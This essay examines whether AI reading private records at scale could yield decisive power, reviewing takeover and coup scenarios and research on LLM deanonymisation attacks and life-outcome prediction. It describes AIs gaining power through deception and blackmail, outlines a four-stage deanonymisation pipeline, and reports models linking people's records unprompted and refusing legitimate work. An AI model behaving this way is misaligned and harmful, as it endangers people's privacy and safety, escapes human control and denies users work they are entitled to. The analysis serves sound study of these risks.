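# Aggregating private data at superhuman speed as a source of financial and social power: what is known and what is speculative

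## The claim and the steps it depends on

Data aggregation means combining separate records about a person or an organisation to learn something that no single record reveals. For example, a pharmacy receipt, a phone's location at night and a list of calls may together show that someone is ill, having an affair, or talking to a journalist. Governments, advertisers, lenders and blackmailers have long done this, but for most of that time they were limited by the labour of reading the files. Language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, can read a page of text for a small fraction of a cent.

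The strongest form of the claim combines arguments from several writers on catastrophic AI risk, none of whom puts it in quite these words. The claim is roughly that a system able to read all of a society's private records at once could be used to identify which companies are about to miss their earnings, which officials have something to hide, which citizens are moving into opposition, and what would win each of them over. The system, or whoever controls it, would turn that knowledge into money and obedience faster than anyone could react. Each gain would bring in more data and computing power, until nobody could resist. The writers who come closest to this claim disagree about how much of the danger has to do with data at all.

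### Who makes the claim

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to making this claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay he published on his own website in January 2026. He argues that "powerful AI" might arrive within one to two years (Fortune, 2026). He uses the term for systems that are more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He lists surveillance, autonomous weapons, propaganda and strategic advice as four tools with which such AI could create or entrench an autocracy. He writes that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world, and could use that access to "read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications". It might then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never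 said so, and find pockets of disloyalty before they grow.

He also describes a version that needs no hacking. The American government could probably record conversations in public places without breaching the constitution. It could never have sorted through so many recordings in the past, but AI could transcribe and cross-reference them to work out most citizens' loyalties. (In February 2026 Amodei returned to the theme in a statement on data that the government buys from brokers.) He makes his boldest claim later in the essay, when he considers whether nuclear weapons would deter an AI-armed aggressor. He suggests that surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country, with no clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. He presents this only as a possibility, and warns at the outset that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood.

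Even here, the claimed power depends only partly on data. The records that the rest of the passage takes for granted come from the claimed ability to break into any computer, which is a matter of hacking. In Amodei's account, propaganda is powerful because an AI companion gets to know a person over years. This uses personal data, but the person provides it in conversation.

Other authors emphasise different routes to power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about military and government AI systems that obey one leader, secret loyalties that a developer could build into its models, and a small group with sole access to the strongest capabilities. Private data could help people carry out such coups but is not essential to them. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, an overview for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three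 routes to rule by a few: seizing existing institutions, growing rich enough to bypass them, and interfering with other people's ability to understand what is happening. The subtitle mentions surveillance, but the argument rests on labour. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, whereas someone who commands an AI workforce does not need the consent of so many people. Hadshar comes closest to discussing personal data when she imagines lobbying tailored to each member of Congress, and she adds that nobody yet knows how powerful such techniques will be.

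Holden Karnofsky gives the simplest version of the argument from labour in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes AI systems no more capable than people. By his estimate, whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money through quantitative trading, break into computers, and recruit human helpers by deception or blackmail. Trading and blackmail both depend on information, but Karnofsky's argument rests on the number and resources of the AIs compared with those of humans. His scenario would still hold if the AIs had no access to private records.

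*The Last Invention of Man* (2017), published in Nautilus and excerpted from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, tells the story of a secret team that grows rich using an AI called Prometheus. The AI runs on computers with no internet connection and a stored copy of much of the web. The team first makes money from online piecework, earning more than two dollars for every dollar spent on computing, until it nears the limit of the available work at about $1 million a day. It decides against trading stocks because selling its own products would earn far more. Within three months, its animated films bring in $100 million a day. The team moves on to inventions, then news channels, and eventually what is effectively a world government. Prometheus uses data to learn what audiences like, plan the company's growth, and later choose political candidates, but none of the early fortune comes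 from anyone's secrets. Because the story is fiction, it can show only that such a path is imaginable. Still, it is telling that Tegmark, who could have chosen any source of wealth, chose neither stolen information nor trading.

So the claim about data can be judged separately from the wider case for AI danger. Karnofsky's argument would lose almost nothing if aggregating private data turned out to give little power. Evidence that AI is becoming more capable in general also does not show that reading everyone's mail would make its reader rich or unassailable.

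### How much power would count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of this debate, called the upper threshold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a level of technological and other advantages that would let an AI achieve complete domination of the world. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this level depends on circumstances, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, since the dominant party may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. The usual historical comparison is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. An attack in the first year would arguably have given the United States control of the world. But the Soviet Union had just survived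 the loss of a great deal of territory and much of its army, and arguably would have survived a handful of bombs too.

Kaj Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), thought a decisive advantage was too high a bar for a discussion of catastrophe, because an AI could wreck civilisation and be destroyed in the process without ever having one. He therefore defined a major strategic advantage as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, with ten million deaths as the rough threshold for a catastrophe.

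Both thresholds lie far above the harms people usually mean when they talk about privacy. Trading on inside information, blackmailing an executive and jailing a dissident are real exercises of power, but a thousand such acts may still not bring down governments, markets or rival firms. To gain a major advantage, the holder of the data must repeat them on a vast scale or aim them at a few critical targets, such as the people who control weapons or the central bank.

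### Why combined records reveal more

*A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), by the legal scholar Daniel Solove, gives the standard account of aggregation, treating it as a harm distinct from the collection and disclosure of data. One fact about a person reveals little, but combined facts can reveal things the person never told anybody and did not expect anyone to work out. Consenting to each disclosure is therefore not the same as consenting to what the disclosures reveal together. Solove also warned that combined data can mislead people who use it to make decisions, because it is incomplete and removes facts from their context.

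The US Supreme Court had considered this problem earlier, in 1989. A CBS journalist and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family company had ties to organised crime, according to a state crime commission. The events in such a record were mostly public already, in the files of various courts and police stations, but the Court ruled that the FBI could withhold its compilation. The justices saw a vast difference between papers that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses around the country and a computerised summary in one place. They called the protection that scattered paper records give "practical obscurity".

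That protection always came from the money and time needed to collect the records. A determined person was free to visit every courthouse, but had to pay the train fares and spend weeks reading. Anything that makes finding and reading records cheap and quick removes the obscurity without changing any document's legal status, which is why the price of machine reading matters so much to the claim.

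### Six steps from records to power

Between a store of private records and lasting power over other people lie six pieces of work.

1. Getting the data. The records sit with banks, phone companies, hospitals, employers and app makers. An aggregator must already hold them, or else buy them, compel their owners to hand them over, or steal them.
2. Reading. Messages, scans and recordings have to become something a machine can search and interpret, slang and irony included.
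3. Linking and inferring. The system decides that two records concern the same person, then draws a conclusion that nobody wrote down.
4. Verification. Someone or something checks that conclusion against evidence independent of the analysis that produced it.
5. Conversion. The holder acts on the information and gets money, influence or control in return. This takes a brokerage account, a police force, an advertising system or a victim who pays.
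6. Keeping the lead. Rivals may buy the same data and run the same models, while victims change their habits, markets absorb the news and courts intervene.

Most actors already have some of what these steps require. A government may already have the data and the police to act on what it finds, and have lacked mainly the ability to read it all. This is partly why Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as his top worry. He ranks AI companies lower because, although they have the models and daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. A criminal gang has to steal its data and can profit from it only if victims are frightened enough to pay. An AI acting for itself would start with little more than the ability to read data and draw inferences from it.

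The authors disagree most about conversion and about keeping the lead. Autocrats today depend on people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei expects AI to remove that limit. He answers the objection that defences would also improve by saying that only a defender with comparably powerful AI could mount them, and that the leader may pull away because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Hadshar takes the same feedback loop seriously but lists ways it could fall short. It might stall and let the laggards catch up. The ceiling on an ability such as persuasion might be low. And people who hold power now, including voters and the press, will fight to keep it if they can tell what is going on. Karnofsky grants that a balance between many owners of AI is a reasonable objection to many horror stories, but thinks it fails if the AI systems side with one another against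 people. That reply doesn't support the data claim when the aggregator is a hedge fund or a ministry with competitors of the same kind.

### What superhuman speed buys

Language models process text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. If each of 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States, produced 10,000 tokens a day in messages, emails, searches and transcribed calls, the total would be 3.3 trillion tokens a day. In 2025 both OpenAI and Google offered small models that read a million tokens for ten cents. At that price, reading all of this text once would cost $330,000 a day, or about $120 million a year. A mid-range model at $3 per million tokens would cost $9.9 million a day, or about $3.6 billion a year. That is less than a twentieth of the roughly $76 billion the American government spent on its national intelligence programme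 in 2024.

People could not do this at any price. Ten thousand tokens is about 7,500 words, or half an hour of reading. Covering everyone would take some 20 million full-time readers, one for every 16 inhabitants. The East German secret police, often cited as the extreme of human surveillance, had about 91,000 staff in 1989, one for every 180 people. Small aggregators also benefit. A gang that had stolen a year of text from each of a thousand people could use the cheap model to read all of it for $365.

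Connecting records takes more than reading each one once. There are about 54 quadrillion possible pairs among 330 million people. Using a model to compare every pair, at 100 tokens each, would cost more than $500 billion at ten cents per million tokens. Practical systems avoid this by reducing each record to a short numerical summary, searching for similar summaries, and using a model to compare only those candidates closely. This makes linking affordable, but the first, crude search may miss true matches. Researchers have measured how well this approach works on anonymous accounts.

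A further limit comes from whatever the machine does not speed up. Take an investigation that lasts 100 days, of which 90 go on reading documents and 10 on interviews, a court order and a visit to an address. If reading becomes instantaneous, the investigation still lasts 10 days. It has become ten times faster, and no improvement in reading will ever make it eleven times faster. Computer engineers know the rule as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

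1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. With *p* at 0.9, a hundredfold gain in reading speed makes the whole 9.2 times faster, and an infinite gain makes it 10 times faster. Amodei's definition of powerful AI contains the same reservation: the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may hold the system back.

A machine can read the files for a million cases at once, but people may still limit how many investigations are completed. If the remaining ten days of each investigation need a detective, a force of 1,000 detectives can complete only ten times as many as before, however many files the machine has read. That limit rises only when machines take over the other work as well. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% raises the limit from tenfold to a hundredfold. The gain therefore depends on which actions need a person, an institution or a physical event. An agent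 can send an extortion email without help, but an arrest takes officers, and a company's earnings come out on the day the company publishes them.

### Why a large search finds mostly the wrong people

Verification can become harder when reading records takes little effort. Suppose a system searches 100 million people for 100 who are planning an attack. The base rate, meaning the share of the population who are plotters, is one in a million. Suppose also that the system detects 99% of the plotters (its recall) and falsely flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It will find 99 of the 100 plotters, but it will also flag about 100,000 innocent people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are plotters, is therefore about 0.1%, or one in a thousand.

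If checking each name takes ten hours, checking the whole list takes a million hours, or a year's work for 500 investigators. A second test as good as the first would cut the list to 98 plotters and about 100 innocent people, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Running another model over the same messages does not meet that condition, because both models will flag a novelist who writes about bombs. Clearing the novelist takes evidence from outside the messages, which somebody has to collect.

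The problem is most serious when targets are rare and errors do serious harm. An advertiser loses very little by showing a thousand people the wrong shoes. A government willing to jail innocent people can act on a list that would be useless to a prosecutor, although it still needs cells and guards, and the arrests make it enemies. Base rates matter much less for the list of dissenters that Amodei describes. If 10% of those 100 million people dislike the government, a system with the same error rates flags 9.9 million of them correctly and only 90,000 people wrongly, a precision of 99%. The assumed accuracy is the weak point in that example, because an analyst can check a predicted plot against the weapon or confession it eventually produces, but has almost nothing against which to check a prediction about an opinion someone has never expressed.

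## Identifying the people behind anonymous accounts

Researchers can score attempts at deanonymisation (linking an anonymous account to a real person) as right or wrong, because who owns an account is a matter of fact. They have known for decades that a few details can single out a person. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated that postcode, sex and date of birth together single out about 87% of Americans. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

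A few details together can identify someone because each one narrows the group of people it could be. Suppose a forum user lives in a city that holds one in 500 Americans, has a job that one in 1,000 have, and has a hobby that one in 10,000 share. If the three traits are unrelated, the chance that anyone else in the country has all three is only about one in 15.

The best-known demonstration used film ratings. Netflix had published nearly half a million subscribers' ratings, with names removed, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could match some of these records to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method gave more weight to films that few people had rated, allowed for small differences in score and date, and accepted a match only when the best candidate scored well above the second best. One later version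 of the formula gives each film a weight of 1/log(1 + *c*), where *c* is the number of people who rated it. A film with 100 ratings then counts about two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.

These attacks all started from tables of data, but most of what people reveal about themselves online is in prose. Language models can turn that prose into a table. Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary comments. Yuntao Du and colleagues later built a system of four cooperating agents that extracted such attributes with 85 to 92% accuracy, but the researchers still searched LinkedIn by hand to put names to the profiles.

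### Four stages from posts to a name

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack that looks for the same person in two collections of profiles. First, a model extracts details from each user's posts that might distinguish the writer, such as a city, a profession or a lasting hobby. A quick search of numerical summaries then draws up a shortlist from the other collection, and a model reasons about the shortlist and picks the most likely candidate, or no one. A final calibration stage ranks the proposed matches by confidence so that the attacker can choose a cut-off. A strict cut-off yields few names, nearly all of them correct, and loosening it adds both names and mistakes.

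In one test on Reddit, the quick search put the right profile among the top 15 candidates for about 80% of users, so the reasoning step that followed could not identify the rest.

### How many people the attack found

The simplest method is to give a profile to an agent with web access and ask who the person is. Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of what remained. It identified 226 people correctly and named the wrong person 25 times, a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The agent identified only nine of 36 Reddit users who had posted their LinkedIn pages for career advice. Without direct identifiers, many of their posts were generic talk about software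 jobs.

A harder test drew on real interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had already matched six of 24 such interviews to their subjects. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 in which the scientists discussed past research. Their agent proposed 11 names. The researchers judged nine correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the candidate's profile. They had no answer key to check these judgments against.

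The four-stage version allowed a much larger test, in which the researchers matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, it found 45.1% of the right accounts, compared with 4.4% for the quick search without the reasoning stage and 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix method. The Netflix adaptation was at a disadvantage because it had to work from 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as employers and programming languages. The 45.1% figure is also sensitive to a few errors, because 99% precision over so few people allows only about four wrong answers. A separate experiment on the size of the candidate pool gave 33.0% under the same conditions.

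Recall was far lower when the profiles contained only opinions about films. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who posted both in the main film forum and in smaller, more specialised ones, and treated each user's two sets of posts as separate people. At 99% precision, the attack correctly matched the two sets for only 2.8% of users. People who post a lot are much more exposed. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. Nearly half the users had mentioned only one film in both places, and just 241 had mentioned ten.

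Lermen and colleagues argue that models use the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise, but make the investigation cheaper. They estimate that their agent does in minutes what could take a person hours, though they did not test it against any investigators. If a search takes three hours at $50 an hour, finding a thousand people by hand costs $150,000, while the agent would attempt a thousand for at most $4,000. Pseudonymous users had the same practical obscurity that the Supreme Court saw in scattered court files, and they lose it for the same reason, which is that scattered information becomes easy to gather.

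### When hardly anyone has a match

The attack is less certain to work on a whole platform. When the pool of Hacker News accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68.3% to 55.2%. Each tenfold increase in the pool lowers recall by about nine percentage points, and a straight line through the results gives 27% for a pool of 100 million. But that pool is more than a thousand times the largest in the experiment, and Lermen and colleagues say that a similar projection for Reddit should carry large margins of error. The 27% estimate also assumes that every target has a match in the pool.

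Real attackers often can't assume that. Most accounts on a large forum may belong to people who don't appear in the attacker's other collection at all, and the right response is then to name nobody. The paper gives a formula for precision that takes this into account:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the base rate, the share of queries (accounts an attacker tries to identify) that have a true match. The true positive rate (TPR) is the same as recall. The false match rate (FMR) is how often the attacker names the wrong person when a true match exists, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is how often the attacker names anyone when no match exists. None of these three rates depends on π, so researchers can measure them once and then calculate precision for any base rate.

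Lermen and colleagues report from this calculation at least 9% recall at 90% precision, even if only one query in 10,000 has a match. They call the trend surprising and cannot confirm it with their data. At that rate, 100 out of a million accounts would have a match, and an attack with 9% recall would find nine of them. To keep precision at 90%, it could make only one mistake across all the other accounts, which requires a false positive rate of about one in a million.

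The researchers ran only 5,000 queries with no true match. One wrong answer among those would imply about 200 wrong names per million accounts, so even an attack that found all 100 true matches would be right only a third of the time. The reported result must therefore come from a cut-off at which the 5,000 queries produced no errors, which the formula treats as an error rate of exactly zero. This would also explain why recall levels off at about 9% however rare the matches become, since π cancels out of the formula when FPIR is zero.

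With no errors in 5,000 unmatched queries, the true error rate could still be as high as three in 5,000, or 6 in 10,000, at 95% confidence by a standard statistical rule. In the example, that rate would produce about 600 wrong names alongside the nine right ones, a precision of 1.5%. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that it is as low as one in a million would take about three million unmatched queries without an error. The 5,000 queries can support 90% precision at this recall only if at least about one query in 18 has a match.

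### People who were not hiding

The test subjects may also have been easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous. To check their guesses, the researchers needed people who had made their identities public, and someone who links a Hacker News account to LinkedIn probably isn't trying to hide. The researchers then deleted the links, but that still left years of comments by people who had no reason to be careful. A reader raised this objection under the researchers' online summary, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, and another replied that the redacted interviews came closest to a proper test.

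Lermen and colleagues accept that the recall they measured may overstate the share of ordinary users their attack would identify. But they see no reason why a well-calibrated attack would make more wrong guesses about ordinary profiles than about the ones they tested. They conclude that any guess it makes is likely to be correct, whatever the setting.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because precision also depends on the number of right guesses. If careful users yield a tenth as many correct names and the same number of wrong ones, precision falls. Wen and Li (2026) provide evidence for this in *AgentDoxx*. They had a model write 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit. Because they knew whom each interview described, they could score fifteen combinations of models and settings exactly. The best five identified 47 to 48% of the subjects.

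Results varied greatly by profession. In answers they rated as highly confident, the models correctly identified 51% of professors on average and 6% of actors. Of these confident answers, 90% were correct for professors and 48% for actors. These figures imply about six wrong names per hundred interviews in both groups. The rate of wrong names therefore carried over from one group to the other, as Lermen and colleagues expected, but precision still fell by nearly half because the models correctly identified far fewer actors.

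Wen and Li also ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had released, which covered other workers as well as scientists. On the first pass, the agent confidently guessed a named person for 61 interviews. Wen and Li then repeated the runs, kept names that came up at least three times out of four, and added a few from other searches, which left 43 matches, or 3.4% of all the interviews. Repeating the runs removes random errors, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. The share is far below the 48% in the synthetic test, partly because the filter was strict and partly because the synthetic subjects were people with public web pages, including 128 journalists and 121 filmmakers. Wen and Li warn against generalizing their synthetic results to the whole population.

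### Linking people without being asked

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reused the Netflix data. They drew pools of 1,000 users, took a few ratings from one user's history, blurred the scores and dates, and asked an AI agent to find that user in the pool. With only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 79.2% of cases and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 in 53.3%. The classical method succeeded in 56.0%, or 60.2% when its tolerance for dates matched the blurring, so the improvement depends on the model. With eight ratings, every method scored above 97%. The agents worked from plain instructions, whereas specialists had to design and tune the original attack.

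The same team tested search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006. They chose 40 histories with repeated references to places, jobs or unusual interests, after removing those in which users had plainly identified themselves. An agent with web access produced ten names that the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. These were unusually revealing histories from a very large collection, so the rate of ten in 40 is weak evidence of how identifiable the average user is.

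Ko and colleagues also tested whether agents would identify people without being asked. Each case in their benchmark, InferLink, has two tables of ten records, with exactly one person in both. In the harmless version, the user asks an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 still linked the shared person's records in 70 to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 0 to 25%. When the user asked for a match without naming a target, the averages rose to 92% for Claude and 85% for GPT-5. Linking is easy with only ten rows per table, so the benchmark measures how readily a model will do it.

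Telling the models to protect privacy reduced linking to near zero in most conditions, but it also lowered their scores for completing the task. When the user named a target, GPT-5's score fell only from 0.87 to 0.82, while Claude's fell from 0.99 to 0.45 because it also refused legitimate work.

### Names the model already knows

There are signs that newer models can do things a human investigator could not. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, April 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the author of 125 words from an unpublished draft. It also recognised a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. Its explanations were often nonsense, and Piper suspects that it was responding to habits of prose that neither she nor the model could describe. Stevens, a blogger with a much smaller following,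 repeated the experiment with his own writing and got the same result (*Claude knows who you are*, 2026).

Two prolific writers are too few to estimate an error rate from, and Piper's other tests went less well. The model failed to recognise friends of hers who publish little under their own names. Several times it named someone else from the same social circle, perhaps because friends pick up one another's phrasing.

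Wen and Li switched off web search to measure how much the models already knew. Three models that anyone can download still identified 15 to 28% of the synthetic subjects, so blocking an agent's access to the web would not stop it from naming people. When web search did return the right name but the model chose a different answer, it named a real, innocent person 82% of the time.

### Removing the clues

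People who publish interviews or chat logs usually run software that masks names, places and dates. Wen and Li ran such software on 143 interviews whose subjects had been identified by at least one model, and at least one model could still identify the subject in 85.3% of them. The remaining clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned beside a project and a span of years. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%, although several models detected the contradictions and attributed them to transcription errors. Instructing the models to respect privacy cut the average success rate to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where a model then withheld a name, its searches had already found the right one.

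Thorough rewriting hides identities better than ordinary masking. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a system called AURA that finds the passages likely to identify a person, replaces them with safer wording, and checks how much useful content survives. It was tested on 53 real interviews that an agent had already traced to a person or small group. After rewriting by the main versions of AURA, three attacking models could identify between 0 and 7 of the 53, compared with 26 to 40 after masking. The rewritten interviews kept 72 to 76% of the information a researcher might want, compared with 95.6% for the masked ones. A method with a mathematical privacy guarantee stopped every attack at its strictest setting, but left none of that information recoverable. AURA has no such guarantee, so a stronger model may defeat it.

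These methods work only before publication, so they cannot help people whose old posts are in archives that strangers have already copied. For such users, Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit bulk downloads, but they are pessimistic about AI companies detecting the attacks because each stage looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

### What a name is worth

Attaching the correct name to anonymous text makes it a record about a particular person. Ko and colleagues point out that once a search history's owner is known, its queries about illness, debt or a family crisis become part of what is known about that person. Whoever identified them can then look up an employer or an address and add other records under the same name.

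To make money from a name or control the person behind it, the finder also needs some leverage over that person. An employer can fire an employee for writing a hostile anonymous review, but a stranger who identifies the same reviewer has only the name, and many forum histories contain nothing their owners would pay to hide. The finder's advantage may also be brief, because a rival could identify the same person the next day for a few dollars.

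## Predicting how individual lives turn out

Records gathered about a person describe their past and present. Anyone who wants to profit from people or control them would also like to know what they will do next, or what will happen to them, early enough to act on it. Social scientists have tested how well records predict this by giving many research teams the same data and scoring their predictions against outcomes the teams could not see.

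### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known of these tests used data from a study of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. Interviewers questioned the parents, and later the teachers and the children themselves, in five rounds from birth to age nine. They also visited homes and tested the children's vocabulary and reading. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams worked with this data, which covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables on each.

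The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance ("grit"), the household's material hardship, whether the household went through an eviction, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training. They could train their models on the outcomes for half the families. The organisers withheld the rest, and nobody knew the final scores until the contest was over.

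The organisers scored each entry as

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades, and Salganik and colleagues report only 0.03 to 0.06 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.19 sounds like modest success, but it means that the typical error in predicting a child's grades was only 10% smaller than if the team had guessed the same average for every child.

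The organisers also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The best entries predicted only somewhat better than this model, and many did worse. Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so combining them helped little.

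Low scores for rare events need careful interpretation. Only 6% of the families in the training data had faced eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictive accuracy. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, an R² of 0.05 at that base rate means that its estimates typically differ from 6% by about five percentage points. A family rated as high-risk might have an 11% chance of eviction, which is nearly double the average but still leaves it about eight times as likely to keep its home as to lose it.

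### Early deaths in Denmark

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) argues that the Challenge made lives look less predictable than they are, and that accurate predictions are possible with sufficiently detailed data. Denmark's national registers cover about six million people and record hospital diagnoses, jobs, incomes and addresses, often to the day. The researchers excluded children, older people and anyone with few income records, which left about 3.25 million people. They turned each event into a short sentence in an artificial language and trained a model called life2vec on people's sequences of events, much as one would train a language model on text.

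In its main test, life2vec used records from 2008 to 2015 to predict which people between 35 and 55 would die in the following four years. Its accuracy of 78.8% attracted wide attention, but this is a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivors that the model identified correctly. More than 95% of the people survived, so predicting survival for everyone would be right more than 95% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

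If 5% of 10,000 people die and the model is right about 78.8% of both those who die and those who live, it flags 394 of the 500 who die and 2,014 of the 9,500 who live. Five out of six people it flags survive. The real model may make the two kinds of error in different proportions, but Savcisens and colleagues also report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.443. Precision and recall can't both be higher than their harmonic mean, so the model must either miss more than half of the deaths or be wrong about more than half of the people it flags.

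The detailed records helped a great deal. A model using only age and sex had a balanced accuracy of 55.5%. The new method mattered less, since an older type of neural network reached 77.8% on the same records. Death in middle age is also easier to predict from hospital records, because illness often comes first. The researchers examined five people who had died despite a very low predicted risk. Two had died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack. Tina Eliassi-Rad, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that the model describes Danish society, not all societies.

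Without health records, social and demographic facts barely predict how long a person will live. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026), the best combination of algorithms used such facts to explain 1.3% of the variation in age at death, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2026) used more than 150 predictors from an American survey on health and retirement, and their models were fairly good at ranking people by risk of death. However, the machine-learning methods were about as accurate as classical statistics.

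### Births in the Netherlands

The Dutch contest PreFer came closer to the position of a government that holds records on everyone. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues asked 147 researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023 (*Births are difficult to predict*, 2026). Some teams used registers of the incomes, homes, relatives, colleagues and neighbours of everyone in that age group, about six million people. Every team could use a survey that also asked about health, values, relationships and plans for children, but it had known outcomes for only 1,382 people.

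The best model built on the registers had an F1 score of 0.59. It identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. The best survey model scored 0.76. It identified 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of the people it predicted would have a child did. The gap was partly due to births being more common in the survey sample, but the survey model still made smaller errors when the organisers ran both models on the same people.

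The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether and when they intended to have a child. A model using only that answer scored 0.64, higher than any score the teams achieved with the register data, and most of the survey entries did not beat it.

Two teams tried the newer methods on the registers. One adapted life2vec, and the other turned each person's records into text and trained a small version of Meta's language model Llama on it. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the conventional decision trees that won. The contest closed in October 2024, and the secure computers the teams had to use limited what they could run, so a larger model might do better.

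Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) give some reason to think so in *LifeSentence*. They trained a language model three times the size of that Llama on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey, then tested how well it predicted the next event in other people's lives and the age at which it happened. It predicted the right type of event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. It got both the event and the age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%, so most of the improvement was in timing. When the next event was the person's death, the model predicted it in 29.8% of cases and the conventional method in 10.3%. The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because every history had a next event and the model never had to predict whether anything would happen.

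### Why the predictions stall

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge, said in a release from the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists were missing some important variables. Sivak and colleagues estimated part of the role of luck by simulating a population in which only age, partnership and a fixed intention determined who tried for a child. How soon people conceived, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed depended on chance. A model given all three facts about everyone still scored only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey population and 0.88 to 0.96 on the register population. Real people also change their minds and lose partners, so the highest achievable score is probably lower. But the best models scored well below those in the simulation,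 so chance of this kind leaves much of their error unexplained.

To look for those causes, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 families from the American study. They deliberately included many children whose grades had been far above or below the best model's prediction. They also split the expected error of any prediction into two parts:

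E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is the outcome, X is everything in the file and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right, called irreducible error, is the spread of outcomes among people whose files are identical. If children with identical files average a grade of 3.0 but range from 2.0 to 4.0, a model that predicts 3.0 for all of them will still be wrong about most of them. The second term, learning error, is the distance between the model's prediction and the true average for people with the same file.

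Some of the irreducible error comes from events that happen after the data end. The teams could use data only up to age nine, so no algorithm could have found the later events in Bella's and Charles's lives. Bella's childhood was stable until her father died, after that cutoff. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles took online classes from the basement for one term, which happened to be the term the study recorded. He played video games and reported a grade average of 1.75, when the model had predicted 3.15.

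Missing variables are easier to remedy, at least in principle, by asking more questions. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning while her mother was caught up in illegal activities, and the data missed this because nobody had asked about neighbours. But the interviewers found no short list of extra questions that would have helped with most children, because different things mattered in different families.

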